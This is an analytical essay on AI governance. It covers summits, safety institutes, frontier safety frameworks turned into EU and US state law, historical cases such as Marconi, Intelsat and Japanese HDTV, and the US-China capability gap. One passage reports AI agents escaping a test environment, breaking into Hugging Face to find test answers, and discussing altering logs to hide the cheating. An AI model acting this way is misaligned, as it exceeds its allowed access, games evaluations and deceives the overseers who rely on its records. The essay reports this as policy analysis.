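The science report, the institutes and their network have outlasted the agenda, though most of them have changed their names. Bengio's report became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out before Seoul, the first full edition before Paris and the second shortly before New Delhi, so the report has continued to cover frontier risk even as the summits moved away from that subject. Wilkinson and colleagues use its division of AI's dangers into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, which is modest evidence that the report gives people a common vocabulary. It cannot make governments act on its findings.

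Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. In 2023 the government had committed £100 million to it over two years. Wilkinson and colleagues write that this is less than major private laboratories spend in a week, and contrast it with an industry estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of that spending goes on buildings and chips, and an institute can test a model without paying to train it. A more serious weakness is that such bodies often depend on voluntary access, which a company can withdraw if it dislikes the questions.

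The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Freedom Bunker, *That's Terrifying*, 2026). The researcher Paul Christiano has advised the government through it on testing advanced models since 2024, so at least some of the original work continued under the new name, which is more than one would have expected from Vance's speech. Governments can have commercial and military reasons to measure what a model can do, even if they no longer want to discuss safety.

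At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union also agreed to launch a network of these institutes, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes*. Members were to share research and make their testing methods compatible. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as well. Engineers can work on compatible tests while their governments disagree about regulation. China is not a member, which limits how widely any common test will apply.

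These institutes survived because they had staff, budgets and work to do between summits. Britain could keep paying for its own institute whatever France or India put on the agenda. The thresholds for severe risk had no institution to maintain them, so they depended on governments still wanting them at the next summit, and evidently too few did.

### The United Nations offers another forum

Countries left out of the early summits had an alternative in the UN, where they did not need a host's invitation. In 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Paris signatories had already reaffirmed their support for both and said that efforts on AI governance should avoid duplication. But the panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report, though it covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. The Assembly appointed the panel's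 40 members in February 2026 over American objections.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (UN News, via Global Issues, 2026) presented the central question as whether AI could benefit all of humanity without causing "catastrophic harm", a phrase missing from the last two summit declarations. *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (Swissinfo, 2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said at the meeting that governance must put people at the centre and asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process.

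The UN has an advantage in legitimacy, since no country can complain that it was not invited. But Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN has the speed or technical skill to keep up with AI, and expect its search for consensus to weaken what it produces. It also can't overrule a powerful member. The first invitation-only summit, at Bletchley, avoided some of these difficulties by inviting few countries. By New Delhi, which had almost 90 signatories, the summits had many of the same problems and lacked the UN's permanent staff.

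### Frontier risk returns by another route

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that combined two of the dangers in the Bletchley declaration. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to their cybersecurity test. According to Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, the agents also set up a discussion forum and debated how to hide their cheating by altering activity logs.

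The incident made it easier to discuss frontier risk with people who had come to talk about other things. At an industry summit in Dublin that October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the recent incidents "early warning shots". He said they were not that major because the systems weren't yet very powerful, but that this could change within the next few years. He wanted the industry to learn from how biology and the nuclear sector contain dangerous material, and supported a standards body that could adapt its tests quickly. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) also quotes Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, who said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

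In November, EU leaders held their first summit on AI, also in Dublin. António Costa, who presides over their meetings, invited two outsiders to open it. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, would speak about competitiveness, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton about society, security and international governance. Hinton planned to pass on a warning from Christiano, who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September and saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Such estimates are highly contested. Jensen Huang, who built up Nvidia, had called an earlier figure of Hinton's "not grounded on science". According to Freedom Bunker, the leaders came mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China.

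Wilkinson and colleagues had predicted in March that rapid progress might need a crisis. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks. In their three case studies (the financial crisis, a 2017 cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic), responses worked best when they could use existing institutions. They therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance and give the safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

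The break-in at Hugging Face has not had an effect on that scale, perhaps because the harm was too small. By mid-November, the planned incident channel between the United States and China still wasn't working, and no new binding international rule had followed. If a worse incident does make new rules possible, governments could build on Britain's institute and the network, and Bletchley would look more successful than the later declarations make it seem.

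The next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, could return to the subject. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The word "safe" has returned, though in the second priority. The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and wants results that last beyond it, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

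Some Swiss politicians want to go much further. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wrote in inside-it.ch's column *Parldigi direkt* in November 2026 that the summit must produce more than a group photograph. He called for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and major banks, and for independent testing of models. Members from all the parliamentary groups have proposed a motion with similar aims, and Andrey says the government now supports it.

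Switzerland also hopes to establish stable processes for international talks, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. These could prevent later hosts from replacing the agenda, as they did with Britain's, but only if those hosts accept them. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reports, and as things stand it will be free to choose another subject.

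## How AI developers' safety policies became law

While frontier risk was disappearing from the summit declarations, the European Union and three American states were making rules that require the largest developers to have a frontier safety framework. This is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required precautions. Developers had already written such policies for themselves, so legislators had existing texts to copy.

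### The four parts of a safety framework

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) says the commitments follow a design by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. The policy has four main parts:

- **Capability thresholds** describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. One was that the model would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks.
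- **Evaluations** test for those abilities. For example, Anthropic would treat a model as showing early signs of being able to copy itself if it succeeded at half of a set of relevant tasks.
- **Safeguards** are the precautions that a model past a threshold requires, both against misuse and against theft of its weights.
- **A rule for when to stop** applies if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release until they were.

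The stopping rule covered training as well as release because a model can do harm before it has any customers, for example if someone steals it.

Anthropic arranged the safeguards in levels, loosely copying the levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3 required security that criminals were unlikely to get past and that even states could defeat only at significant expense. Anthropic left level 4 for later, but promised to define the tests for it before training any level 3 model.

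When Anthropic announced the scheme, it hoped other developers would adopt it and policymakers would find it useful. Both happened within about two years, but later versions mostly left out the rule for when to stop.

### How other developers came to have one

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated medium or lower to be released, and high or lower to be developed further. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which used "critical capability levels" as thresholds. If a model reached one too early, the company would pause work or add other precautions.

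Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for both frameworks. The timing fits, but Anthropic has an interest in this account, and there were other influences. ARC Evals was promoting the same design, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic's advantage in 2023 was having a complete draft when others needed one, not having the most capable model, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead.

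The idea spread well beyond these three developers in May 2024, when 16 companies made commitments at Seoul. They came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included one Chinese company, Zhipu. They promised that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Nobody had the power to enforce these promises, and several companies had published nothing when the Paris summit opened.

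### What legislators kept and what they left out

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to show developers of general-purpose models how to comply with its AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models, whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks under the Act whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A sample framework from METR (2025) draws mainly on this chapter and secondarily on the common elements of companies' own policies, so the two were evidently similar enough to combine.

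California passed its law, SB 53, that September. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides unusually direct evidence that lawmakers copied industry practice. Legislators found that the major developers had already established such frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough, so the law made the practice compulsory. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended New York's RAISE Act, repeats this finding almost word for word.

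New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not include the prohibition.

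California also dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes the audits as starting in 2030, which would have given the new auditing industry time to grow. Illinois then included audits in its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

The table compares each text with Anthropic's original policy.

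| Text | Kept | Weakened or dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | All four parts | Refusing to develop or deploy a model is a last resort | A deadline for publishing |
| EU code, 2025 | All four parts, with companies setting their own level of acceptable risk | Companies may decline to sign | Reports to a regulator, and outside evaluation in most cases |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Thresholds, assessments and "mitigations" | No rule for when to stop, only a review "as part of the decision to deploy" | A duty to "comply with" the company's own framework, and to report serious incidents within 15 days |
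| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same ten subjects as California | The earlier bill's ban on release | A description "in detail", incident reports within 72 hours, and filing with a state office |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Largely the same as California and New York | Framework duties start only in 2028 | Yearly independent audits |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively created a national standard, since developers operate their models in all of them. The states' requirements differ mainly on audits, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique to Illinois. The audits start in January 2028 for companies that already qualify as large developers.

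The state laws kept the parts of the template that burden a leading developer least. A company that already writes a framework loses little by having to publish it, whatever its competitors do, but it may lose its lead if it stops training while a competitor continues.

### Chinese commitments and published tests

China is the clearest test of how far the template has spread, because neither Anthropic nor American legislators have authority there. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. They promised to test their models for dangers and be more open about the models' abilities and limits, much as the companies at Seoul had done.

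The closest Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's policy came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their July 2025 framework has "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" that models shouldn't cross. It calls for suspending work on a model that crosses a red line, and in this respect is closer to Anthropic's original policy than the American state laws are. But the laboratory can't require DeepSeek or Alibaba to follow it.

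Fewer developers have published safety results than have signed safety commitments. In mid-2025, Concordia AI found that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results. The number may have risen since, and companies can run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders have little evidence that most signatories changed their practices. Chinese researchers and officials also had their own worries about dangerous models, so similar wording doesn't prove that they adopted a rule they would otherwise have rejected.

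American and European rules could reach some Chinese developers through their foreign customers. New York's law covers large developers whose models operate in the state, wherever the company is based. But DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used about 3 percent of the computing power needed to fall under the law. Later Chinese models may be large enough to be covered, but the state would have to collect any fine from a company with few assets there.

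### The Brussels effect in AI

The EU has a much larger market than California, and many people expected its AI rules to spread furthest. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the most careful version of this forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, two years before the AI Act became law. They separated a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide as Bradford described, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules. They tentatively thought both were likely for parts of the AI Act.

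Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and EU law requires it to keep detailed records of each decision. Maintaining a separate version for other countries would cost €3 million a year, while keeping the records everywhere would cost an extra €1 million, so the company sells the European version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this was most likely for some of the products that the EU's AI Act calls "high-risk", such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. They estimated that high-risk products made up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market.

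The EU has delayed those rules, partly because European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Most of the rules were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The company in the example therefore doesn't need a European version yet.

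The delay weakens the forecast but doesn't refute it, since the rules may still spread once they apply. Siegmann and Anderljung relied partly on the EU's high regulatory capacity, and the EU wasn't ready to apply its own rules on time. Companies now also have reason to expect further changes, so they may wait before redesigning products for the world market.

The EU has had more visible influence over general-purpose models, which the original proposal did not class as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung thought there might be a de facto effect for these models too, and that legislators might add rules for them. Both predictions now look right. The EU's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and Anthropic uses one compliance framework for California's law and other regulatory requirements. However, much of the EU's safety chapter had come from American developers and the non-profit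 that advised them. The size of the European market helped make this template binding.

The evidence for a de jure effect is mixed. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, has a "high-impact" category that resembles the EU's "high-risk" one. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to be more likely than the United States to copy the EU, but China has mostly kept to separate rules for particular AI services. They also mentioned a possible "California effect" on federal law, but so far California's influence is easier to see in New York and Illinois.

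### When a developer loosens its own policy

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one paused while others continued. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

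Anthropic's new policy keeps a promise to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind. Anthropic will then wait until it matches their precautions.

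The first promise is strongest when Anthropic is furthest ahead and ends as rivals catch up. The second depends on knowing what competitors do in private, which Anthropic admits will often be difficult. Neither promise requires a delay when the companies are close together and one is careless, which is probably when the original pledge would have mattered most.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the subject closely think the company broke its commitments. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company "to a mast". Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but a promise to stop is worth much less if the company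 can remove it when stopping becomes expensive.

California's law does little to prevent this. Suppose a developer's framework says the company won't release a model while outside testers can get instructions for a biological weapon from it, and the testers succeed. If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its own framework and may have to pay up to $1 million. But it could first change the framework to say that it will "consider" the testers' results. The law requires the company to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but sets no minimum level of safety for the new version.

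Anthropic's pledge may never have been subject to the law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. It did so in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can therefore make its most ambitious promises in a document that it isn't legally required to follow. But it still can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, so continuing to advertise a pledge it had abandoned would be legally risky.

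In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". This is accurate, but developers can still abandon them openly. Two months later, Anthropic abandoned its pledge and published a long explanation, which is roughly what the law would have required if the pledge had been in the compliance framework.

The state fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with just over $500 million in revenue, California's maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation. New York can charge up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Under the EU's AI Act, the limit for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in revenue could owe up to €300 million. The Act's duty to reduce serious risks also still applies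 if a company loosens its own policy, so European law is considerably harder to escape that way.

### Whether the leaders wrote rules to suit themselves

Established companies often benefit when regulation turns their existing practices into legal duties, because newcomers have to pay to catch up. Anthropic supported California's bill, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other leading developers already followed. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge a similar danger of industry capture when private bodies write AI standards, but think careful design of those bodies can keep it under control.

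The usual form of this objection is fairly weak here, because the laws exempt most newcomers. A start-up that trains a very large model but earns less than $500 million a year has to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. The laws put a heavier burden on its established competitors, which must also have a safety framework.

A stronger objection is that developers' existing practice became the upper limit of what legislators would require. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after a large lobbying campaign by the technology industry. New York dropped a proposed ban on releasing dangerous models, and California dropped proposed audits. Most of the duties that survived were ones the leading companies had already accepted. We can't tell how much of this was due to lobbying and how much to legislators' own doubts about untried rules.

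Illinois shows that the limit can change. Its audits will let outsiders regularly check whether large developers' claims are true, although a company whose framework promises little could pass easily. Congress could still override all three state laws. Anthropic argues that it shouldn't unless federal rules on catastrophic risk are at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own policy proposals. A company that wanted only the weakest rules would have little reason to ask for this, though Anthropic would again be supplying the draft for the rules.

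## Three technological leaders whose rules did not last

The internet protocols, GSM and nuclear safeguards are famous largely because people still use them, and this creates a selection problem. Suppose 20 technologies each had an early leader that tried to set the rules for everyone, and five succeeded. A historian who starts from the rules in force today will find a leader behind each of the five and miss the 15 that failed. The historian may then conclude that a lead is usually enough, even though only one leader in four succeeded.

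Studying only successes also makes it hard to tell which advantages mattered. If a leader with a large installed base or the first draft has failed, that advantage can't have been sufficient by itself. Marconi's wireless company had the largest network of stations, the United States could have built a satellite system without its allies, and Japan had high-definition television when nobody else did. None of them kept the rules it wanted. These three cases show some of the ways leads fail, but not how often they do.

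### Marconi's refusal to answer rival ships

In the early 1900s Guglielmo Marconi's British company led in wireless telegraphy, which let ships exchange messages with the coast. The company told its operators not to communicate with rivals' equipment. Balbi recounts in *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy* that the German Kaiser's brother, sailing home from America on a ship with German apparatus, could not reach either side of the Atlantic because operators at Marconi stations refused to answer.

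By refusing to answer ships that used rivals' sets, Marconi kept the benefit of its station network for its own customers. Suppose a shipping line's routes pass 100 coast stations, and Marconi runs 80 of them. A rival's set reaches only the other 20, so the line will probably choose Marconi even if the rival's set is better and cheaper. If every station has to answer every ship, both sets reach all 100, and the line can choose on price and quality.

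Germany invited eight other countries to Berlin in August 1903 to discuss such a duty. Seven of the nine, including the United States, France and Russia, agreed to propose it to their governments. The British and Italian delegations agreed only to pass the text on to theirs, and stated their reservations in separate declarations, which Howeth (1963) reproduces in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. Italy would accept the duty only if the other systems came with guarantees of range and reliability. It also couldn't publish technical details of its stations, because it had promised Marconi to keep them secret.

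Italy had signed a contract with Marconi a few months earlier. He let the government use his patents free of charge, and in return Italy's commercial stations would communicate only with Marconi equipment for 14 years. When Italy asked him to relax the terms, he replied that communication between different systems was technically impossible and that his rivals had copied his inventions. In 1905 he offered to cancel the contract. His company's managing director later wrote that Italy had no chance of accepting, since it would have lost free use of the patents. According to Balbi, the naval officer Luigi Solari, one of Italy's delegates in 1903, was also being paid by Marconi's company at the time.

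Britain had contracts with Marconi too, and it already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables. The United States, France and Germany saw Marconi's policy as an attempt to extend that dominance to wireless. This gave them a strategic reason to oppose him, besides wanting to help their own manufacturers.

At a larger conference in Berlin in 1906, Britain accepted the principle of communication between ships and the coast but asked for exceptions. The American ambassador, also a delegate, describes the negotiations in Tower (1906), *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*. The American delegation answered Marconi's technical objection by pointing out that the US Navy was using eight different systems together. It also wanted ships to answer each other, which the British delegate promised to fight "tooth and nail". Tower gives his own delegation most of the credit for the result,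 so he may understate Germany's contribution.

All 27 states signed a convention that required coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. A government could exempt some coast stations if it opened others nearby that would serve all ships. Twenty-one states signed a separate agreement that applied the same duty between ships, but Britain and Italy did not.

The convention worked against Marconi because governments controlled the coasts and licensed the ships. Each member government promised to impose the duty on private companies under its authority. Members could set their own terms for messages from stations outside the convention, and their coast stations could refuse to transmit to ships from non-member countries. A country that stayed out to protect Marconi therefore risked having its own ships refused service, as he had refused his rivals' ships.

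The convention took effect in July 1908. Marconi relaxed Italy's contract in 1911 so that Italy could ratify the convention and attend the next conference, in London. The United States, despite its efforts in Berlin, did not ratify until 1912. That year's London convention moved ships' duty to communicate with each other into the main text (UK Foreign Office, 1913).

Marconi's company survived the loss of its rule quite well. The convention didn't cancel its patents or make shipowners replace its equipment, and the company remained a leading supplier of ships' radio for decades. Its operators did have to change their distress signal, because they had been using CQD and the Berlin regulations adopted SOS. In 1912 the *Titanic*'s operators, who worked for Marconi, sent CQD first and then SOS.

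### Comsat's majority and the date for renegotiation

The American lead in communications satellites was at first more than modest. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology. However, everyone expected the gap to narrow, and the United States couldn't run a global system alone because it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and to agree on radio frequencies.

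Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build the system with foreign partners. In August 1964 the United States and its allies signed an interim agreement that set up what became Intelsat, an organisation through which they would jointly own the satellites. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives Comsat 61 percent of the votes, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, but the treaty lists 61.

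The American majority was safe even if many more countries joined. The agreement limited newcomers to a combined 17 percent and reduced everyone else's share in proportion, so Comsat would always keep at least

61 × (1 − 0.17) = about 50.6 percent

Comsat still needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote beyond its own share for major decisions, such as which satellites to build. The European members together had 30.5 percent, while Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so Europe could block a decision if it stayed united. But on some urgent matters the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply without Europe. Comsat also managed the system, which included choosing most contractors.

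In return, the Europeans got a date for renegotiation. The committee that ran Intelsat had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. Members aimed to have new terms in force by 1970. The new agreement took effect three years late, but it greatly reduced American control. The table draws on the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) and on Forethought's account.

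| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, in force February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | Based on use of the system, up to 40% |
| Major decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 in some cases | Two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors |
| Can the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | No |
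| Management | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Body where each state has one vote | None | An assembly of member states |
| Regional satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a consultation procedure |

With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could stop others from reaching two thirds. But a measure could also pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes they had, so the United States needed at least three other governors on its side to block anything.

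Under the proposer model, Washington should have done better, because the interim terms were to stay in force until a new agreement replaced them, so Comsat would have kept its majority if the talks had failed. But members could withdraw on three months' notice, and some had growing alternatives. France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build a communications satellite. The United States would launch it only as an experiment, which helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane. Washington had also promised in 1964 that every member would have a say in policy under the permanent arrangements. I suspect all of this mattered, though the two agreements don't show how much.

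Forethought sees the outcome as a trade in which the United States gave up later influence for speed and control over early decisions. This fits what the American negotiators expected, which was that they would have to make promises about the permanent terms. But a trade doesn't account for everything the United States lost. For example, it wanted to keep the ban on regional systems, and the other members wouldn't agree.

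The early decisions lasted much longer than Comsat's majority. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had planned to use satellites in lower orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Under Intelsat, the American government instead secured satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which suited poorer countries and the military better. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969 and had almost no international competition for over a decade. Its members kept the system after taking control from Comsat and did not privatise it until 2001.

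Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. In 1964, American negotiators agreed to renegotiate Intelsat's terms later, although they expected to be in a weaker position by then. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to accept such a deal if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

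### Japan's system for high-definition television

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, began research on sharper television in the 1960s. Its system built each picture from 1,125 lines, while existing broadcasts used 525 in Japan and North America and 625 in most of Europe. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies could supply cameras, recorders and screens for it, and no other country had a complete system ready.

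In May 1986 Japan asked the ITU's radio committee, meeting in Dubrovnik, to make its high-definition television system the world standard for producing programmes, though countries could still choose how to broadcast them. The United States and Canada supported the proposal, partly because a common format would make it easier to sell programmes abroad. European governments objected, and because the committee worked by consensus, their objections postponed the decision until its next full meeting in 1990.

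The Europeans reasonably objected that Japan's system showed 60 half-pictures a second, like existing television in Japan and North America, while Europe used 50, and converting between the two could make movement look uneven. They also feared for Philips, Thomson and other European manufacturers, which had already lost much of the video recorder market to Japan. Refusing did Europe little harm at the time, since viewers were fairly content with the television they had. The Europeans used the delay to develop their own system, with 1,250 lines and 50 half-pictures a second.

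Japan and Europe might have ended up with two incompatible analogue systems, much as they had with colour television. But American regulators wanted high-definition broadcasts to fit into television stations' existing channels, and an analogue signal had to lose a lot of detail to fit. In June 1990 the American company General Instrument proposed a fully digital system. Digital compression saves space by, for example, sending only what has changed since the previous picture. Other American groups soon had digital designs too, and by early 1993 the regulators' advisers had ruled out NHK's system, the last analogue one left in the competition.

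Japan had already started broadcasting in analogue high definition. In February 1994 a senior official at its telecommunications ministry suggested switching to digital, but manufacturers protested so strongly that he retracted the remark the next day. Japan introduced digital high-definition broadcasts in 2000 and ended the analogue service in 2007. Its early lead delayed the switch because manufacturers and early buyers had already paid for analogue equipment. Japan's PDC phones were also advanced but found few users abroad.

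Europe's resistance didn't save its own analogue system, which European governments abandoned in 1993 when they too turned to digital broadcasting. The American digital standard didn't become the world standard either, because Europe and Japan each developed their own. All three standards used digital compression, which the negotiators in Dubrovnik had not been asked to consider.

Part of NHK's production format survived. High-definition pictures now have 1,080 visible lines, but the standard signal between studio machines still has NHK's total of 1,125, even in European studios working at 50 half-pictures a second. Japanese companies also kept selling much of the world's professional camera equipment. Japan might therefore have kept more of its production standard if Europe had accepted it in 1986, but its analogue broadcasting system would probably still have become obsolete.

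### What each leader could have done about it

A coalition of followers defeated Marconi's rule because each member controlled part of the network he needed. He could perhaps have avoided the treaty by answering rival ships for a fee. Britain suggested a similar compromise in 1903, with a higher charge for messages from ships that used another system. Marconi would have given up his exclusive network but kept some income from it. The owner of a network that crosses borders has to consider what governments can do together, even if none of them could build a competing network.

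Comsat lost its majority through a renegotiation that the United States had agreed to in advance. Washington wanted a working system quickly, and if it had refused to set a date for renegotiation, the Europeans would probably have held out for better terms at the start. The 1964 terms were easier to accept because nobody expected them to be permanent, which fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over lasting agreements.

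Japan had far fewer ways to guard against a newer technology replacing its system. It might have offered Europe a version with 50 half-pictures a second and won agreement in 1986, but it couldn't have negotiated over a digital system that didn't yet exist. Its best protection would have been to keep the production format separate from the broadcasting method, and to delay selling analogue sets until it was clearer whether digital compression would work.

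## Whether an AI lead of months is long enough

Marconi, Comsat and Japan's broadcaster each led for several years and still did not end up with the rules they wanted. In AI, the best Chinese models can do roughly what the best American ones could do seven months earlier. That lead seems far too short to set lasting rules, but software spreads much faster than radio stations or satellites.

### How far ahead the leaders are

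Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. It reports that every model to hold the top score since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. President Trump's estimate is much higher, at a year or more.

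No American firm has a comparable lead over the others. In late 2025, Epoch's scores were 154 for Google's best model, 152 for OpenAI's and 150 for Anthropic's, and the margins of error overlapped. The best Chinese models scored about 145. A country can therefore stay ahead for years while its companies keep overtaking each other.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and keeps some unpublished so that developers can't train for them. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI 2026). On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model did about as well as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu's June model six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

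Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both open models it tested were Chinese. The shorter gap comes from 70 small tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also warns against using the results to draw conclusions about abilities other than cyber.

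All these tests compare models that developers have released or let testers use. A company may have a better model that nobody outside has seen, so the real lead could be longer or shorter.

### Why a small gap in scores can be a long gap in time

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at one kind of programming on Arena, a site where people compare AI models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In another test with 41 software flaws, the American models took full control of the target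 about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did.

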